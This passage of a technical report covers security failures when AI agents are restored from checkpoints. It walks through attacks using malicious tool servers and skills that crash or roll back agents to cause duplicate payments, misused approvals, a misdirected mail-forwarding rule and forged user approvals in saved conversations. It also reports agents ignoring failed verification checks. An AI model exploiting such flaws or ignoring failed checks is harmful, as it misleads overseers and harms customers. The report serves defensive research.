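If the deletion service checks only the token's signature and expiry date, it deletes Bob's data. The approval log shows the manager's approval for Alice, and the execution log shows two deletions. An auditor would have to compare the logs to find the deletion that nobody approved.

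Including the customer's name in the signed token would have prevented this. The service could have compared "Alice" with the name in the request and refused to delete Bob's data without looking anything up. But this wouldn't prevent duplicate refunds, because a token for an $80 refund on one order would still match a second $80 refund on the same order.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, with the open model Qwen3-32B. They simulated the outside services as tool servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One version of the approval service checked only the token's signature, and another also recorded each use. In a second experiment, they tested whether a restored agent would repeat a payment.

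| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reusing an approval, signature check only | Succeeded in 2 of 2 attempts |
| Reusing an approval, server records each use | Refused every time |
| Payment followed by a crash and restore | Paid twice in 10 of 10 trials |
| Payment without a restore | Paid twice in 0 of 10 trials |

Chance has little effect on this result, even with only two attempts, because a service that checks only a signature will accept the same token every time. More attempts would mainly have shown how often the model uses the token on another customer. Zheng and colleagues tested only one model in one framework, so the experiment doesn't show whether other agents would refuse.

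### Why request identifiers miss the second payment

The simulated bank in the payment test rejected any transfer whose identifier it had already processed. Payment services such as Stripe also use identifiers to recognise a repeated request.

This works when ordinary software repeats a saved request. A restored agent may write a new one. In the example that Zheng and colleagues give, a user asks the agent to send Bob $500, and the attack proceeds as follows:

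1. The agent writes a transfer request with the identifier a1b2c3d4, and the bank pays.
2. The agent contacts Bob's service to confirm that the money has arrived.
3. Bob's service returns a malformed response, which crashes the agent.
4. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent writes the request again, this time with the identifier f9a8b7c6.

The bank has no record of the second identifier, so it pays again. Bob receives $1,000, but the agent's conversation shows only one transfer. Bob only needs to run a service that the agent contacts after paying, without access to the bank or the agent's software.

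Zheng and colleagues point out that a model may produce a different request when rerun, even with its temperature set to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Memoir's method of rerunning a request after a crash is therefore unsafe for an agent.

A developer could have ordinary software compute the identifier from the request instead:

identifier = Hash(task ‖ recipient ‖ amount).

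The second transfer would then have the same identifier as the first if the model filled in the same recipient and amount. If the model wrote "Bob Smith" instead of "Bob", the identifier would change and the bank would pay again. The method would also block a user who wanted to send Bob $500 twice in the same task. In the deletion example, no identifier would help, because deleting Bob's data is a new request and should have a new identifier.

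Repeated actions also happen without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues collected reports of LangGraph steps that ran again after a run resumed and CrewAI workflows that sent the same email twice. They found similar reports for Claude Code, Cursor and several other products, and say that framework maintainers have acknowledged the problem. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session doesn't undo effects outside it. These reports concern repeated actions rather than used credentials, unlike the one about Vault.

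### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose placing a proxy, also called ACRFence, between the agent and its tools. The proxy logs every irreversible tool call with its details, the service's response and any approval the agent used. After a restore, it compares each new call with this log before forwarding anything. It then either replays the earlier response or requires a fork, meaning here a deliberate new branch of the agent's work. The rule has three outcomes:

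| New call after the restore | Example | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| Same intent as a logged call | $500 to Bob with a new identifier | Returns the saved response, so the bank receives no second request |
| Different intent | Deleting Bob's data instead of Alice's | Blocks the call, shows the earlier action and requires an explicit fork |
| Reuse of a spent credential | Alice's approval token again | Rejects the call or tells the agent that the token is spent |

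In the attack on Bob's data, the request has changed and the token is already spent, so declaring a fork would not be enough to let the deletion through. The new branch doesn't inherit the old branch's approval, so the agent would have to ask the manager again.

A second language model judges whether two calls have the same intent. This saves developers from writing rules for every tool, and the proxy needs the model only after a restore. But the model can make mistakes. If it mistakes two different refunds for the same one, the proxy returns the old response, and the agent reports a refund that the customer never receives. If it mistakes a repeated refund for a new one, the proxy asks for a fork, and a user who agrees may pay the customer twice. An attacker who knows how the comparison works could also try to mislead the model with an ambiguously worded request.

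Zheng and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They didn't implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the judging model would be wrong. Recognising a spent token should be easier, because the proxy could look for an exact match in its log. This check gives much the same protection as the server-side record that blocked every reuse in their experiment, and it could help a company that can't change the service. Like a revocation list, the log must be kept outside the agent's sandbox to survive a restore.

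### When a repeated request is ambiguous

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves that, in frameworks that pause a run while a person decides, even a perfect judge cannot always distinguish a repeat from a new request. Suppose the manager answers "yes" to a paused refund, and an identical "yes" arrives later. The agent should do nothing more if the network delivered the same message twice, but it should issue the refund again if the manager wants a second branch from the same point.

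If the two messages match in every detail, the framework has to treat both situations alike. If it reruns the action with probability p, it mishandles the accidental duplicate with probability p and the deliberate branch with probability 1 − p, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. The request therefore needs a marker, such as a number that changes with each deliberate attempt or a flag that indicates a fork. ACRFence would replay the old response when the requests match, so someone who wanted the second refund would have to declare the fork.

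Khan, an independent researcher, tested how five agent frameworks continue a saved run and compared them with a set of proposed rules. The rule for approvals, consume-once, has two clauses:

- At most one request may use up an approval.
- A request sent to an approval that is already used, or to a finished run, must cause no further action unless it asks for a fork.

A framework can satisfy the second clause and still break the first. Suppose two requests use the same approval from the manager, and the framework saves the result of the first refund and returns it to the second request. The customer receives only one refund, but the record shows a single-use approval used twice.

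Khan also paused a LangGraph run for approval, answered it, and then sent a different answer to the same checkpoint, using a method that LangGraph's documentation presents as a way to start a new branch. LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. In all 80 test runs, which used two Claude models, the agent repeated the action according to the first answer. A manager who goes back to a paused refund to change "yes" to "no" could therefore cause a second payment. Khan found the fault in all five LangGraph releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. LlamaIndex Workflows, another framework, followed each answer correctly.

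### Several processes answering one approval

In 80 LangGraph runs with the same two Claude models, repeating an answer after the run had finished never caused another action. The failure appeared when several requests arrived close together.

A web service often has several worker processes that share a database. Suppose a manager double-clicks "approve", and two workers each receive the answer. Both load the paused run from the database before either has finished, both find the approval unused, and both issue the refund. The run has accidentally forked, even though nobody restored an older version.

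Khan reproduced the failure without a language model, using a simple test action in place of a refund, and counted the actions in a separate ledger. When two processes answered the same approval, the action ran twice in all 10 runs. LangGraph reported no error, and its saved state afterwards showed only one branch.

Khan then varied the test, using 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 processes, four spreads of arrival times up to 25 milliseconds, and two kinds of database. Khan ran each of the 40 combinations ten times. In 36 of them, the action ran once for every process in every run. Over all 400 runs, the action ran 2,628 times. It would have run 400 times if each approval had worked only once, and 2,640 times if every process had always succeeded. When 16 processes answered together, one approval led to 16 actions in all ten runs on each database.

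This happens because LangGraph doesn't reliably record an approval as used until the step that depends on it has finished. Until then, any other process can use the same approval. Khan measured this by making the step take longer and spreading out the arrivals of four processes. The table shows the average number of actions per approval, calculated from Khan's results for SQLite, one of the two databases.

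| Added duration of the step | All arrive together | Spread over 0.1 s | Spread over 0.5 s | Spread over 1 s | Spread over 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A real step may wait several seconds for a language model or a payment service, long enough for someone to click again or for a program to retry. The processes don't have to share a machine either. Khan placed one beside the database and another at the end of a slow network link, and with a five-second step, the action ran twice in all 10 runs. In an earlier attempt with a two-second step, the distant process always arrived too late to repeat the action, which fits the same explanation.

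A single-use token checked by the refund service would stop the extra payments. If the manager's approval is only an answer stored in LangGraph, the service receives several ordinary requests, each with a valid credential.

### Duplicates missing from the agent's records

Khan needed a separate ledger because a restored run's own records can be wrong. Khan tested CrewAI's promise not to repeat completed work, using a two-step workflow in which each step added to a running total. The second step crashed after the first had finished. After the restore, CrewAI ran the first step again, but the final total was the same as if it had run once, because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its starting values. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's records looked correct. Khan had not yet tested CrewAI's teams of agents, for which the documentation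 makes its strongest claim about skipping completed tasks.

DBOS, a system that records each step's result for reuse after a crash, did better. Khan killed a DBOS process while it waited for approval, and the new process reused the recorded result of the first step instead of repeating the action. DBOS also has an explicit command for starting a fork. It ignored a duplicate answer sent after the run had finished, but Khan did not test it with several processes answering at once. However, DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer.

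*Resume Means Resume* is a preprint from August 2026, and its experiment code was private at publication. Khan repeated many of the tests on other machines, but describes this as a check by the same team, not an independent reproduction. The paper discloses that one result file attributed to a second machine was a copy of the first machine's file with the machine's name changed. Khan has since added an automatic check for such copies. The results apply to releases available in July 2026, and framework developers may since have changed the behaviour, as they had already done with two earlier LangGraph faults. Wu and colleagues credit both Khan's work and *ACRFence* with exposing important parts of the problem, but say neither analyses the security of checkpoints and rollback comprehensively.

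### Claiming an approval before acting on it

Khan's repair, part of a package called REMIT, makes each process claim the approval before it can act. The first version failed because it tried to claim the approval when LangGraph saved the manager's answer, which happens while the approved step is already running. The second process therefore received an error only after it had repeated the action.

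The working version makes the claim earlier, when a process loads the paused run:

1. The process requests the saved checkpoint from the database.
2. If the checkpoint contains a pending approval, REMIT tries to insert a row with the identifiers of the run and the checkpoint.
3. The database allows only one row with that pair of identifiers, so only one process can insert it.
4. Any other process receives an error before it runs a step.

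With the repair, the action ran exactly once in all 10 runs on each database, and in all 10 runs with the processes on two machines.

This protection is off by default in REMIT because LangGraph uses the same operation to load a run and to display its status. If a monitoring page opens the paused refund, the page may claim the approval, and REMIT will then reject the manager's answer. Developers can prevent this by marking the page's requests as inspections.

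Claiming first also creates a problem if the process crashes before it pays the refund. The row shows that a process claimed the approval, but not whether the customer received the money. The next attempt would presumably find the row and fail, much as a program can lock itself out by raising a monotonic counter before it saves its state. Before releasing the claim, an operator would have to check whether the refund service had paid.

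### Restoring the claims

REMIT keeps its claims in the same database as LangGraph's checkpoints. Khan's crash tests killed processes but left the database current, so they don't show what happens when someone restores an older copy. The design suggests that restoring one would make a used approval usable again.

Suppose the refund agent pauses for approval at 10:00, and an operator backs up the database at 10:30. At 10:40 the manager answers "yes", a process claims the approval, and the refund service pays the customer. At 12:00 the operator restores the 10:30 backup. The database again lists the approval as pending, and the row recording the claim is gone. If the earlier "yes" arrives again, or the manager approves the request a second time, REMIT will let one process continue. The customer then receives a second refund, even though REMIT has allowed only one claim since the restore.

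A backup taken after the refund finished would not cause this, because it would show the run as complete. A backup taken while the refund was in progress would contain the claim, so REMIT would probably refuse another attempt, leaving the same uncertainty as after a crash. If the operator started the restored database beside the original instead of replacing it, each database would have its own list of claims and could accept the approval once.

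Keeping the claims in a separate database would help if the operator restored only the checkpoints. The restored pause would have the same identifiers, so the surviving row would block it. But if someone rewound the agent to an earlier step and let it reach the approval again, LangGraph would create a new checkpoint with a new identifier, and the old row would not match. The manager would get another request and might approve it without knowing about the first refund. To catch the duplicate, the refund service would need its own record of what it had already paid on the order.

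## Restored agents acting on outdated authorisation, 2026

Paying twice on one approval is only one way a restored agent can act on an authorisation that no longer fits the situation. Wu and colleagues catalogued the others. They start from a property they call execution continuity. After a restore, the security-relevant states, decisions, assumptions and effects that an agent carries forward must fit together as they would in a valid run without a restore. They describe five ways a restore can break this:

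- Incomplete internal state coverage: the checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's own state that later steps depend on.
- Inconsistent checkpoint state: the restored parts come from different moments, such as a passed test from after a repair and files from before it.
- External state mismatch: the restored state relies on something in the outside world that has since changed.
- Unbound nondeterministic replay: the agent repeats a step, gets a different result, and still uses an approval or check that belonged to the original one.
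- Unrecorded external effects: something the agent did in the outside world persists, but the restore removes the agent's record of doing it.

All of these can happen even when the checkpoint is intact and the restore works correctly. Restoring a revoked permission is a case of external state mismatch, while restoring a used approval usually involves an unrecorded effect.

### When saved state no longer matches the world

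With s for saved state and W for the outside world, as before, Wu and colleagues define a compatibility test, Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the judgements and assumptions in s are valid in W, and 0 if they aren't. If the platform saves a checkpoint at time tc and someone restores it at time tr, a mismatch occurs when

Γ(s(tc), W(tc)) = 1 and Γ(s(tc), W(tr)) = 0.

In the refund example, the 10:00 snapshot contains the assumption that the agent may issue refunds. The authority agreed at 10:00, so Γ(s(t2), W(t2)) = 1. After the 11:00 revocation it no longer agreed, so at 12:00 Γ(s(t2), W(t4)) = 0. The saved state is the same in both expressions, so nobody can find the problem by inspecting the snapshot alone.

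A mismatch doesn't always lead to an unauthorised action. If the refund service looks up the permission, it refuses the request even though Γ is 0. Wu and colleagues give an example with no such safeguard, in which an agent saves a list of employees who may receive sensitive documents. After one employee leaves, someone restores the agent, and it sends the former employee the next document. An ordinary email service would deliver it because it doesn't check who still works at the company.

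Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue that a system should decide whether a checkpoint is fit for reuse when a failure occurs, using the evidence and policy current at that time. An approval stored with the checkpoint counts only if it still applies. They also show why a bad restore can go unnoticed when the result is successful. In their example, checkpoint A contains an approved document, and the newer checkpoint B contains an edit that failed a check. An agent that resumes from B and later repairs the edit produces a valid document, even though the policy ruled out resuming from B. Similarly, if a restored agent issues a refund using a revoked permission, the refund looks like a completed task.

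### A forwarding rule on the wrong mailbox

Wu and colleagues built an attack on Cline that made a user's authorisation apply to the wrong object. The agent is preparing a mailbox migration and may test changes on a disposable mailbox but only inspect the real one. The mail service stores which mailbox the agent last selected and applies each forwarding rule to that one. The attacker controls a tool server that checks compatibility but cannot change either mailbox.

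1. The agent selects the test mailbox and writes the planned forwarding rule to a project file, so Cline saves a checkpoint. The agent then creates the rule on the test mailbox, as the user authorised.
2. The agent selects the real mailbox for a compatibility check.
3. The attacker's server causes an error. The user restores the earlier task history and leaves the files as they are.
4. The agent is back at the point where the rule is still pending, so it sends the request again. The mail service applies the rule to the real mailbox, because that was the last one selected.

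The real mailbox now forwards its email. Wu and colleagues ran this against a mail service they had built for the test.

Nobody had revoked any permissions in this case, and a live permission check might not have helped. The agent was using the user's own session, so if the user was entitled to manage both mailboxes, the check would have passed. Naming the test mailbox in the request would have made it safe, just as naming Alice in the deletion token would have protected Bob's data.

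An authorisation can also go out of date without a restore. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent with several sessions open at once. One session requested approval to write to a file. Before the write happened, a second session obtained its own approval and changed the same file. The software then carried out the first write, overwriting the newer contents. It had checked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permission was current, but not whether the file had changed. This happened in one live run. In controlled tests, comparing the file's current version with the approved version blocked all 160 conflicting writes.

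Zhang and colleagues also tested Cline for comparison and found that its checkpoint restore behaved correctly. This is consistent with the mailbox attack, in which Cline restored exactly what the user selected, but the checkpoint had never included the mail service's mailbox selection.

In another attack by Wu and colleagues, a user followed a malicious skill's advice and rolled Hermes back to files containing malware. The agent then released those files because the cleaned versions had passed a scan.

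### One approval, two payments

The attack on LangGraph used a valid approval for a second payment. The workflow checks an invoice, asks the user for approval, pays, verifies the receipt and records the transaction. It pays and verifies the receipt in the same step, and LangGraph saves its progress only when that step finishes. The attacker controls the service that supplies the receipt.

After the user approves, LangGraph saves a checkpoint that shows the payment as authorised but not yet made. The payment service then pays, but the receipt service returns a failure, so the step doesn't finish and LangGraph saves no new checkpoint. When the run resumes from the old checkpoint, the agent pays again on the same approval. The payment service works as designed, but the workflow hasn't given the payment a fixed identifier that would expose the repeat.

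Verifying the receipt in a separate step would have let LangGraph record the payment sooner, but the run could still fail between the payment and the save. If the payment is recorded first, a failure in between leaves a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows. They caused a failure between the two operations, resumed from the latest checkpoint, and counted the cases in which the agent repeated a completed action or skipped one it had never taken.

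| Action | Workflows | Failures when the action came first | Failures when the record came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

The rates are this high because the researchers placed every failure in the gap. The rates don't measure how often real crashes happen there. Programs with monotonic counters must also either raise the counter first or save their state first.

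Whether an agent records an action before or after performing it, a crash between the two steps can leave active a credential that someone meant to withdraw. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new cloud credential and crashes before recording its identifier. After the restore, the agent requests another and manages only that one, so the first stays active and untracked. An agent that records first could note that it had revoked an old token it was replacing, crash before contacting the authority, and skip the revocation when it resumed.

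Zhang and Liu allow for cases in which the agent cannot tell whether an action took place. A checkpoint may be fit for reuse even when the agent is not permitted to act from it automatically, because a retry might repeat a change in the outside world. The agent should then stop or ask for review.

### How often the failures appeared

Wu and colleagues used 347 traces from two collections of agent tasks to see how common the five failures are. TerminalBench supplied 241, covering work such as programming and system configuration, and AgentBench supplied 106, covering operating systems, databases and a simulated household. They ran each task on five frameworks, all with the model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 executions. Their software looked for possible failures in the record of each execution, then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint to see whether those failures occurred.

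The table counts the executions with each failure, out of 347 per framework.

| Framework | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent state | External mismatch | Nondeterministic replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
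| All | 1,166 (67.2%) | 489 (28.2%) | 198 (11.4%) | 1,174 (67.7%) | 40 (2.3%) |

E2B had no incomplete or inconsistent internal state because it pauses the sandbox and saves its disk and memory together, so the agent's files and running programs all come from the same moment. But the snapshot still excludes the permission authority and every other outside service, and 55 of the E2B executions had an external mismatch. A more complete snapshot could make a revocation harder for the agent to notice, because it also returns the conversation to a point before the administrator's 11:00 message.

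CrewAI and Cline had no mismatches in the benchmark tasks, but this does not show that either framework checks the outside world. Wu and colleagues attribute CrewAI's result to its saving checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent had come to depend on anything outside, though elsewhere they say it saved them after each completed task. Cline's result reflects the tasks and the chosen checkpoints, since the mailbox attack did produce a mismatch.

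Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks did anything lasting outside the test environment. An agent that issues refunds or sends email all day would have far more opportunities to cause them. The researchers also checked the results by hand and found no errors in the count of external mismatches, but their software had missed 10% of the unrecorded effects, so the true number was about 44. They then selected 30 confirmed failures of various kinds and used a malicious skill to attack each one, and all 30 attacks succeeded.

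### Why 11.4% is not a rate of returned permissions

Wu and colleagues counted a change as security-relevant if it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, which covers much more than permissions. In the same executions, they found 1,357 phrases that tied saved state to outside conditions, most commonly "now" (222) and "current state" (178). A date that had changed by the time of the restore could therefore count as a mismatch. The experiment was also looser than the formal definition, because it confirmed a mismatch when a relevant outside condition had changed, even if the saved judgement was still valid. For example, if an administrator raised a refund limit from $100 to $200, the change could count even though the saved belief that an $80 refund was allowed would still be correct.

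Neither benchmark focused on approvals or revocation, and each task ran in an isolated sandbox where no administrator withdrew permissions. A random checkpoint from within one task also differs from the latest checkpoint, which automatic recovery would normally use, and from a month-old snapshot, which an operator might restore after a serious fault.

An actual rate would depend on how often a restore goes back past a revocation, and on how often the resource then accepts the agent's request. Suppose administrators revoke an agent's permissions λ times a day on average, at random moments, and someone restores a copy that is a days old. The probability that at least one revocation has happened since the copy is

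P = 1 − e^(−λa).

With one revocation every 90 days, P, the probability that a copy predates a revocation, is about 0.05% for a copy an hour old, 7.5% for one a week old and 28% for one 30 days old. These figures only illustrate how much the age of the copy matters. They would be too low if revocations and restores cluster, which may happen because a security incident can prompt an administrator to withdraw an agent's permissions and an operator to restore its machine on the same day.

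Ma and colleagues tested revocation directly, though without restoring a snapshot. Their fresh checks stopped 112 operations, 16 in each of seven situations, including a revoked permission, an expired permission and a changed policy. A version of the same software that relied on the authorisation from the start of the session stopped none of them. That version had passed every test involving forged or replayed evidence, but it could not detect that a genuine authorisation had lapsed. The tests did not measure how often agents hold outdated permissions.

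In another of their experiments, with four language models, agents continued with unprotected operations in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported a failed check. A restored agent that learns of a revocation might likewise ignore it.

### Settings and messages in resumed sessions

Coding assistants also save the setting that controls how much an agent may do without asking. According to Docker's documentation for its agent software, a resumed session keeps its stored safety mode. In the autonomous mode, the agent runs every tool call without asking the user. A user who has since chosen a stricter default could therefore get the looser mode back by resuming an old session.

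According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), resuming a Claude Code session from the terminal restores its permission mode unless that mode was bypassPermissions, the most permissive one, in which the agent acts without asking. Users have to choose that mode again.

A resumed agent's saved conversation may also contain a forged approval. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a forged record to the saved conversations of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and all three loaded it as a message from the user. Anyone able to edit a saved conversation could therefore insert a false approval such as "the manager has agreed". The experiment tested whether the products prevent such forgeries, not how often an attack would succeed. Wu and colleagues' attacks use genuine checkpoints, so they don't require forgery.

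### Reported flaws and the search for an incident

A few web searches, which did not cover news archives, found no public report of an AI agent in real use regaining a revoked permission through a restore. None of the reports that Zheng and colleagues collected describes such a case. An incident could also go unnoticed, because the agent would present a genuine credential and the authority's log would show no new grant.

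The closest published cases are three flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on a user's own computer and can connect to other devices. None involves a snapshot, and the advisories describe what an attacker could do, not attacks that took place. In each case an administrator's revocation left another route to the same access open:

- CIRCL's *GHSA-Q99W-VH6V-Q3V7* (2026) describes a device that could regain its revoked access without new approval, because it still had an open session with pairing rights. The developers fixed this in version 2026.5.26.
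- OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) describes a gateway that loaded its login settings once, at startup. It went on accepting old tokens after an administrator had replaced them.
- GitLab's *GHSA-89hr-6x2p-8xjv* (2026), a duplicate advisory since withdrawn in favour of the original, describes connections that stayed open after an administrator had revoked the token or removed the device.

Restoring a snapshot could bring back the gateway flaw after an administrator had dealt with it. Restarting an affected gateway should make it load the new settings and reject the old token. But a snapshot taken before the token was replaced would include the running gateway with its old settings in memory. After a restore, the gateway would probably accept the old token again until someone restarted it.

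## Keeping the revocation record where a restore cannot reach it

A service can avoid the OpenClaw gateway's flaw by comparing each token with a single number that the permission authority keeps up to date on another machine.

### The revocation-epoch check

The authority keeps a revocation epoch, E, for each agent and copies the current value of E into every credential it issues. This copy is called e.

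1. To grant a permission, the authority signs a credential that names the agent and the permission and contains e = E and an expiry time x.
2. To revoke the permission, the authority deletes it from its records, raises E by one and saves both changes before confirming.
3. When a request arrives, the resource checks the signature, reads its own clock and obtains E from the authority. It carries out the request only if

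e = E and now < x.

With E starting at 7, the restored refund agent fails this check:

| Time | Event | E at the authority | e in the agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The authority grants the permission | 7 | 7 |
| 10:00 | The platform saves a snapshot | 7 | 7 |
| 11:00 | The administrator revokes the permission, and the platform deletes the token | 8 | No token |
| 12:00 | Someone restores the snapshot | 8 | 7 |
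| 12:05 | The agent requests a refund, and the refund service refuses | 8 | 7 |

The token fails because its number, 7, no longer matches the current one, 8, even though its signature is genuine and it doesn't expire until 17:00. The agent can't get a new token either, because step 2 also deletes the refund permission. If step 2 only raised the number, the agent could exchange its old token for one with e = 8. Every other copy of the old token fails too, so the administrator doesn't have to find all the sandboxes started from the snapshot.

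The old token also stays invalid if the administrator grants the permission again. Suppose the agent gets it back at 14:00 with a limit of $50 per refund. The new token contains 8, and the 09:00 token, which has no limit, still contains 7. If the refund service checked only whether the agent may currently issue refunds, it would accept the old token again.

If e is higher than E, either the resource's copy of E is outdated or someone has restored the authority from a backup. The resource should refuse the request and fetch E again. The authority needs its own protection against going back to an earlier E, such as a version floor or a counter kept on several machines.

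An epoch can cover a single permission, one agent, or all agents. With one epoch per agent, revoking an agent's refund permission also cancels its token for reading orders, so the agent has to renew that token. Separate epochs for each permission avoid this, but the resources then have more numbers to track. A single epoch for all agents would make every agent renew after every revocation. With 1,000 agents and ten revocations a day, the authority would issue about 10,000 replacement tokens a day, compared with about ten if each agent had its own epoch.

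An epoch doesn't stop an agent from reusing a single-use approval, because using the approval doesn't raise E, so the authority still has to record each use. An epoch also doesn't help if someone steals the authority's signing key, because the thief can write the current epoch into a forged token. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* recounts an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Looking up each token individually could expose a forgery, because the authority would have no record of issuing it.

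### How long a revoked token keeps working

Wes (2026) recommends measuring the time from the revocation command to the final denied access in the security newsletter article *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*. A console may confirm a revocation immediately while a service keeps using a cached answer.

Without a lookup, this exposure depends on when the authority issued the token. A token issued at time i with lifetime L expires at i + L. If the administrator revokes it at time r, it keeps working for

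i + L − r.

For a 60-minute token, the longest exposure is just under 60 minutes, when the authority issues the token immediately before the revocation. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average exposure is 30 minutes. A service that accepts tokens up to two minutes after they expire, to allow for clock differences, raises the maximum to 62 minutes.

If a service caches lookup answers for 30 seconds and fetches one just before the revocation, it may accept the revoked token for up to 30 seconds. An agent that can issue a refund every two seconds could issue 15 in that time, compared with 1,800 in an hour.

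Other delays add to this. If C is the time the service caches an answer and d is the time a revocation takes to reach all of the authority's servers, the longest exposure is

min(L, C + d).

With d = 5 seconds, the 30-second cache gives a total of 35 seconds. Caches in sequence also add up. If a gateway caches the authority's answer for 30 seconds and the refund service caches the gateway's answer for another 30, the total can reach 60 seconds plus d.

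An epoch check has the same exposure as a token lookup if the service refreshes E as often as it would refresh the lookup. The epoch check needs less data because one number covers all of an agent's tokens. The authority can send the refund service the current epochs of all its agents in a single message.

A Token Status List also lets a service download the status of many tokens at once. The authority assigns each token a position in a signed list, and one bit at that position can show whether the token is still valid. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. Services can cache the list, so a revoked token may still work until they download the next one.

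The authority can also push an event to the refund service as soon as it revokes a permission. The OpenID Foundation maintains a standard for such messages, the Shared Signals Framework. Delivery usually takes seconds, but if the event gets lost, the service will keep accepting the token until it expires. Heartbeat messages can limit this delay. If the authority sends one every ten seconds and the service stops accepting requests after 30 seconds without one, cutting the connection gives the agent at most 30 more seconds. The service also has to detect events lost between two heartbeats, which it can do, for example, if the authority numbers them.

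Each event should contain the new epoch, such as "E = 8", instead of an instruction to add 1. The service can then keep the highest number it has received, so duplicate or late events do no harm.

| Method | What the refund service uses | Longest exposure | Effect of restoring the refund service itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone, 60-minute token | Its own clock | 60 minutes | None, if it corrects its clock first |
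| Token lookup at every request | The authority's record | The delay between the authority's servers | None |
| Token lookup cached for 30 seconds | A recent answer | 30 seconds plus that delay | May bring back an old answer |
| Epoch fetched every 30 seconds | A recent value of E | 30 seconds plus that delay | May bring back an old E |
| Pushed events without heartbeats | The events it has received | Seconds, or until expiry if an event is lost | Loses the events received since the snapshot |

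The authority has already delivered the 11:00 event and may not send it again, so a restored service that relies on events has to fetch the current epochs before it accepts requests.

### The NIST guidance of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) published its final guidance on protecting tokens from misuse. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends that tokens last at most one hour and that services reject expired ones. The guidance is voluntary and also covers tokens used by AI agents.

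Under this limit, any access token in a snapshot more than an hour old would have expired. The refund agent's token, valid from 09:00 to 17:00, would not meet the recommendation.

NIST also warns that people often leave agents' keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. A sandbox snapshot would copy all of these files. NIST says the loss and misuse of static, long-lived tokens is the root cause of many serious security incidents.

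The one-hour limit matters most for self-contained tokens, because revoking them everywhere is not always possible, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The final guidance covers sharing revocation status and signals that end a session. MeriTalk reports that NIST added references to current and emerging standards in these areas after receiving nearly 250 comments on a draft it published in December 2025.

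Software developers had already begun comparing their products with the draft. Łaskawiec (2026) sent the developers of Keycloak, an open-source login server, a message titled *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*. It noted the draft's suggestion that authorities provide a way to revoke specific tokens, and also discussed Token Status Lists. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that many of the risks around agents' identities come from poor governance of trust, including "weak revocation paths", rather than from token formats or encryption.

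### Clocks and caches inside the restored machine

The 30-second limit holds only if the cache is on a machine that keeps running. Suppose the refund service trusts a gateway inside the agent's sandbox. At 09:59:50 the gateway checks the token with the authority and caches the result, "active", for 30 seconds. The platform saves the snapshot at 10:00:00, when the result has 20 seconds left before it expires.

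After the 12:00 restore, the sandbox's clock may still read 10:00:00. If so, the gateway treats its stored answer as valid for another 20 seconds and forwards refund requests an hour after the revocation. Correcting the clock may not fix this if the gateway measures the age of its answers with a timer that doesn't count the time between the snapshot and the restore. Each restore can allow another 20 seconds of requests, so 180 restores would add up to an hour.

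The gateway could discard its cached answers whenever a change in a number such as VM-GenerationID indicates a restore, but this again fails against someone who controls the host.

It could also put a new random number in each query and accept only a signed answer containing that number. This normally prevents anyone from reusing an answer recorded before the revocation. However, Ristenpart and Yilek found that restored machines can generate the same random numbers again, so a recorded answer might match the new query. The refund service avoids these problems by contacting the authority itself, because restoring the sandbox doesn't change the service's clock or cache.

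### When an honest restore looks like theft

Agents with short-lived access tokens often have a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that they exchange with the authority for the next access token. Under refresh-token rotation, the authority replaces the refresh token each time the agent uses it and stops accepting the old one. If a thief copies the token, either the thief or the agent will eventually send it after the other has already used it.

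*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025), another standard for the protocol, explains that the authority cannot tell which of the two is legitimate, so it revokes the active refresh token as well, and the legitimate client has to obtain authorisation again.

A restored agent can trigger the same response. Suppose nobody has revoked anything or stolen a token:

1. At 10:00 the platform saves the sandbox with refresh token R1.
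2. At 10:30 the agent exchanges R1 for a new access token and R2.
3. At 12:00 an operator restores the snapshot to repair a damaged disk.
4. At 12:05 the agent presents R1. The authority has already replaced it, so it treats the request as a sign of theft and revokes R2.

If the original sandbox is still running, it can no longer renew its access either. The same can happen without a restore if the agent crashes after the authority issues R2 but before the agent saves it.

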